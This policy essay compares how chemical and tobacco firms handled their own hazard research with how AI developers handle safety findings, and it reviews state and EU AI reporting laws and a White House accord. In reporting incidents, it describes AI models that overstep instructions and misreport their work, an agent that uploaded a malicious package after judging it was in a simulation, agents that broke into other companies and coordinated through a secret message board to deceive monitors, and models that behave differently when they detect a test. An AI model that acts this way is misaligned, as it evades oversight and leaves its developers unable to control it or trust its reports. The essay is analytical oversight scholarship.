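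Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont partly because it was an unlikely offender. It was large and respected, could afford to reduce its pollution, and had a reputation for thinking ahead. If the threat of lawsuits, regulation and disgrace did not deter DuPont, those threats are not always enough. A single case cannot show how often they fail, and Shapira and Zingales do not claim that it does.

A better test would begin with a list of hazards chosen before anyone knew how the companies had handled them. The studies that many companies sent to the EPA under its 1991 audit programme would be a useful start. Researchers could check which findings had already appeared in journals and which had led to a product change. The sample would still leave out companies that did not volunteer for the programme and those that had never looked for harms.

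## What carries over to AI safety teams and what does not

These explanations came from the older cases, so they need testing on other companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are suitable because all three pay scientists to study the harm their own products may do. Most of what these companies did was already public, which makes this an easier test than a true forecast, but each prediction in the table could have turned out wrong and still could.

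| Prediction | Reason from the older cases | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish findings about dangerous abilities more readily than findings about harm to current users or jobs | People already harmed can sue or demand new rules | Frank studies of current harm, or suppressed tests of dangerous abilities |
| Developers act more readily if the delay is short or they have another model to sell | 3M and the chip makers gave up little | A developer gives up its best model for a year while rivals sell theirs |
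| Developers disclose sooner what outsiders could discover | 3M reported PFOS in blood once other laboratories could detect it | Prompt disclosure of events that nobody else had noticed |
| Developers become less candid as lawsuits grow | Philip Morris withdrew DeNoble's paper | A developer publishes damaging results on a subject it is being sued over |

### How the predictions fare

Developers publish a lot about dangerous abilities. OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its Critical level in cybersecurity, while its economists reportedly struggled to publish research on economic harm. But OpenAI also published its estimates of users in mental distress and its earlier model's poor test scores. Google reportedly blocked a paper showing that Gemini was less safe than its rivals. So the prediction fits the evidence on jobs well, though that evidence comes from anonymous sources at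 one company, and it fits the evidence on harm to users poorly.

A better explanation may be that developers publish a finding when they can announce a remedy with it. OpenAI had retrained its model before it released the figures on distress, but it cannot stop a model from affecting employment by retraining it. However, this explanation was devised to fit evidence already known, and it does not account for the reports OpenAI has published since September 2026 of misbehaviour that it has not fully fixed.

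The prediction about short delays has held so far. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, it had an earlier version to go back to. It released a successor to the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra about seven weeks later, although it could not have been sure in September that the wait would be so short. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic was restricting its Mythos model to trusted partners such as banks and large technology companies, and had just added another 150 organisations. Anthropic had other Claude models to sell to everyone else. No developer has yet had to decide whether to accept a long, expensive delay, and Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause if it ever faces that decision.

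Companies also seem to disclose incidents faster when outsiders are likely to discover them. OpenAI quickly announced its part in the Hugging Face breach, but took between 38 and 114 days to disclose three cases that happened largely inside its own tests. Google confirmed its May incident in September, after press coverage. Anthropic is the exception, because it published within a week of finding the intrusions even though the two victims it managed to reach had not noticed them.

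Anthropic had started looking only because of OpenAI's announcement. Meta has since disclosed an incident of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Once one developer admits that its models have broken into other companies, its rivals have to wonder whether theirs have too, and reporters start asking them. Tobacco companies avoided this kind of pressure by agreeing not to do certain research in their own laboratories.

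### Lawsuits and the copyright documents

OpenAI published its figures on users in distress while a family was suing it over a teenager's suicide. By the test set for the prediction about lawsuits, this counts against it. Anthropic's share prospectus also fits the prediction poorly, because fear of shareholder lawsuits gave the company a reason to describe its risks at length. Companies probably disclose more when they can be sued for silence and less when their own studies can be used against them in court.

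The copyright suits show some of the second effect. News publishers, including the magazine Mother Jones, have sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft for training models on their articles. On 4 September 2026 the publishers filed an 84-page brief that quotes documents they obtained in discovery. Mother Jones published extracts:

- Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, wrote that people would come to see the training as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions".
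- Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the company was building replacements for the work of people who shape society's culture.
- A study by Microsoft found that people who used AI search clicked on 90 per cent fewer news articles than people who used an ordinary search engine.

The Microsoft study is hazard research in the ordinary sense, because it measured harm a product might do to publishers. The extracts also show that some employees had thought about economic harm well before the public argument over it.

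After the publishers sued, OpenAI built a filter that stopped its models from reproducing the plaintiffs' articles, but not other publishers' articles. The plaintiffs say the purpose was to keep them from gathering evidence. A more innocent explanation is that a company accused of copying has good reason to stop. Hecht worried about the effect, whatever the motive, and warned of an "accidental cover up" in which rights holders would find it harder to see what the companies had used.

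The suit has also led to research that might not otherwise exist. An expert working for OpenAI searched 20 million ChatGPT responses for runs of 25 words that matched a news article, and found more than 400,000 matches with Mother Jones alone. Some of these may be quotations that both ChatGPT and Mother Jones took from a third source.

Mother Jones is a plaintiff, and its lawyers chose the quotations. The original documents are still sealed, so nobody outside the case can read the quotations in context. The quotations also concern copyright, not safety tests. But they became public about two years after the magazine sued, whereas the public waited 31 years for Brown & Williamson's best-known memo. AI employees can now expect strangers to read what they write at work, so some will write less.

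### Warnings that also advertise

AI developers talk publicly about the dangers of their product, and some critics think this is a way of selling it. Exxon, by contrast, did not use the risk of serious climate damage to advertise its gasoline.

In 2026 dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that there was a "limited window" to prepare for cyberattacks carried out by AI. They asked governments to fund cyber defence and to give hospitals and water utilities access to defensive AI. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reports that JB Branch, of the campaign group Public Citizen, said the plan would enrich Silicon Valley. He also said that if the threat was serious enough for urgent government action, it justified binding rules on the companies.

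Branch is right that the companies would gain customers from their own proposal, but marketing explains some warnings much better than others. A developer that announces its model can break into well-defended computers also tells buyers that the model is very capable. Nobody buys a model because it oversteps its instructions and misreports its work, which were OpenAI's stated reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. So a developer's frankness about how powerful its models are is poor evidence that it would be frank about how they fail.

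### Harms that nobody has measured yet

DuPont's managers already had test results for the tap water when they met in 1984. But the worst harm that AI developers worry about has not happened, so their safety teams have to estimate it.

Hazard researchers have made forecasts before. Exxon's scientists predicted in the early 1980s that warming would become detectable around 2000, and Molina and Rowland warned about ozone loss before anyone had measured it. In both cases, executives used the lack of measurements as a reason to wait, and AI executives could do the same.

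Forecasts of AI catastrophe are harder to check than Exxon's climate forecasts. Exxon's modellers worked from known physics, and later temperatures showed that they had been roughly right. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Nobody could check that estimate if everyone died, and survival wouldn't disprove it, because an event with a 10 per cent chance usually doesn't happen. Researchers can only check smaller predictions along the way, such as when models will learn to get around a particular safeguard.

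Liability also works badly for such a harm. A company worth $500 billion that causes $2 trillion of damage can lose at most a quarter of what it has cost other people, so even if it were certain to be sued, the threat would deter it too little. And a court can't award damages until somebody has been hurt.

Many of the harms that safety teams study have already happened, including break-ins and bad answers to people in distress. For these, the older cases are a fairly good guide.

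### Research that helps the product, or an attacker

An AI developer can sell the results of some safety research, because customers who let an AI agent run their accounts want the agent to follow instructions and report honestly. DuPont could not sell anything it learned about PFOA in its workers' blood.

But Philip Morris also hoped to sell the results when it set up DeNoble's laboratory, and it closed the lab once the legal risk outweighed the prospect of a new cigarette. Commercial value protects research only while that value lasts, and only on subjects where the company and the public want the same thing. Their interests sometimes differ. Users gave higher ratings to flattering answers, and people who depend emotionally on a chatbot keep coming back to it. Meta's experiment with hiding like counts helped teenagers but reduced engagement, and the company did not agree to hide the counts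 by default for all teenagers until its 2026 settlement with the states.

AI developers also have a safety reason for secrecy that tobacco companies lacked, because a detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen could help an attacker. They want to protect trade secrets too, and Anthropic cited both safety and commercial reasons for its redactions to METR's study.

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the full text for five years. Philip Morris's readers had no such notice and could not know that a paper was missing. It would still help if an outsider read the redacted passages and said which ones were dangerous to publish.

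### Staff who can leave and executives who could die

DeNoble was good at his job, but Philip Morris could close his laboratory and still make cigarettes. AI developers, by contrast, compete for a small number of researchers, and a company that ignores them may lose them to a rival. OpenAI gave up its exit agreements soon after it became public that Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign one.

However, leaving is a poor way to get a finding published. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI over its economic research, and the public still has not seen the disputed studies. Most people who resigned in 2026 shared opinions rather than test results, perhaps because of confidentiality agreements. A departure also removes someone who might have argued for caution, and those who stay may own shares that lose value if the company slows down.

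The executives of AI companies say they are building something that could kill them too, but sharing the risk may not make them more careful than tobacco executives, who could choose not to smoke. Ethyl's executives breathed the same air as everyone else, and 3M's presumably had PFOS in their blood, as almost every American did. The comparison is not exact, because those harms were slow and each person bore only a small share of them.

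An executive who is frightened of his own product may still carry on if he expects his rivals to. Suppose he puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, and thinks it would fall to 9 per cent if his company alone stopped and to 1 per cent if every developer did. By stopping alone, he would lose the company and remove only a tenth of the risk, so he has much more reason to call for everyone to stop than to stop first. Dario Amodei's behaviour fits this, since he asked all developers to slow down, but the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was letting evaluators in. Mother Jones makes a similar comparison with copyright, where the publishers argue that the industry would be better off if every company paid for articles, but that each company gains by taking them for free.

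### Models that outsiders cannot reach

AI companies can keep secrets more easily than Ethyl could. Any well-equipped chemist could have measured lead in the 1930s, although few did, but outsiders cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. This is a worse problem because some of the danger comes before release, as in the Hugging Face breach, for which an unreleased model was mainly responsible.

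Developers usually release their models within months, and then anyone can study what they have released. Outsiders waited far longer to learn what DuPont knew about PFOA. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government about a month's access to advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) notes that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. A month is long enough to test a model's hacking skills, but access just before release does not help if a model escapes during training.

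Access also doesn't make researchers independent. A 2021 study by researchers at Toronto and Harvard, quoted by ZNetwork, found that 58 per cent of university scholars of AI ethics looked to large technology companies for money. When the study also counted graduate funding and previous jobs, the share was 97 per cent of those whose funding it could trace. The wider measure is crude because it counts an old job as much as a current grant. Still, leaded gasoline showed the danger of having almost everyone who understands a hazard depend on the companies that sell it.

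### Models that may notice the test

A rat's understanding of an experiment does not affect whether vinyl chloride gives it a tumour, but a language model may behave differently if it works out that it is being tested. Mythos 5, for example, uploaded its malicious package after deciding that it was in a simulation. It is more worrying that a model could behave well in every test and badly afterwards.

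Expectation effects are a milder form of the problem in research on people, and Meta blamed them for the results of Project Mercury. AI developers can try to make a test look like ordinary work. They can also search records of real use, as Anthropic searched its 141,006 test runs for real break-ins. These methods may become less effective as models improve, and Anthropic has warned investors that its ability to measure alignment may decline.

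The older cases help least with this difference. Their main lesson is about companies that knew of a harm and kept quiet. An AI developer could honestly publish every result it has and still mislead the public because the model had misled the developer.

### What the law makes developers report

Three American states and the European Union now impose reporting duties on developers of the most advanced models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (Mishcon de Reya), and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

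| Law | Incident reports go to | Deadline | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Public risk summary with each new model; confidential summary of risks from internal use, usually every three months |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The same, plus a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts every two years |
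| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | The same as California, plus a yearly audit |
| EU, AI Act and code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity | Updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority about an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury. Under the EU code, developers also give the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, according to the law firm BCLP.

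The deadlines are short, but much depends on what counts as an incident. California and New York define a "critical safety incident" as one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
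- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The Hugging Face breach did not kill or injure anyone, so only the last definition could cover it. A lawyer could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI's monitors by coordinating through a secret message board. The state would then have to show that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, which the state laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI might well have had no duty under these laws to report the breach, the largest known break-in by AI agents. The EU code seems to fit better, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI's own disclosure rules also cover many events that the state laws leave out.

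Section 8(e) of the chemicals law, by contrast, requires a company to report evidence of a risk even if nobody has been harmed. The nearest equivalent for AI is the regular summary of risks from internal use, which covers models the public has never seen. The state AI laws also do more than section 8(e) to discourage companies from staying ignorant of risks, because a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk. But the developer writes the framework itself, and none of the three state laws requires it to report findings about users' mental health or about jobs. The laws may therefore widen the gap between how much developers publish on dangerous abilities and how much they publish on everything else.

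The public will see few of the incident reports. California and New York exempt them from public-records requests, and each will publish only anonymised totals once a year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. This protects details that could help an attacker, but outsiders won't be able to tell whether anyone has acted on a warning or whether it has sat unread, as thousands of chemical notices once did at the EPA.

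California and New York also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A similar rule for climate change would have applied to what Exxon's executives said in public. The penalties are modest. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. They apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so even a $3 million penalty is less than 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue.

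Lawsuits may cost far more, and a company may hesitate to send a regulator a report that a plaintiff could use. The European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm network act legal doubts whether that principle will hold in practice.

### Audits and the White House accord

New York's bill originally required outside audits too, but legislators removed the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that only Illinois requires them among the three states. Illinois's audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

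Under an earlier version of the Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor could read unredacted versions of everything the developer had published under the law, though perhaps only on the company's premises and without taking notes. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer then had 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

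DuPont could not have kept its cord-blood data from an auditor who had that kind of access and knew to ask for it. But Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and how good its internal controls are. The auditor does not decide whether the developer's safety thresholds are sensible. A developer could raise a threshold as its models approached it, publish the change with a justification within 30 days, and still pass the audit.

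The White House accord of 29 September 2026 provides for outside checks sooner. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have both an internal team and an external auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of each company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

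In the accord, the companies promised to ensure that their models do not break into other systems in unintended ways, a risk that the state laws largely miss. But the accord has no legal force, and the auditors report to the company's own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or single testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out shared standards, but until those standards exist, each company can choose its own auditor and test.
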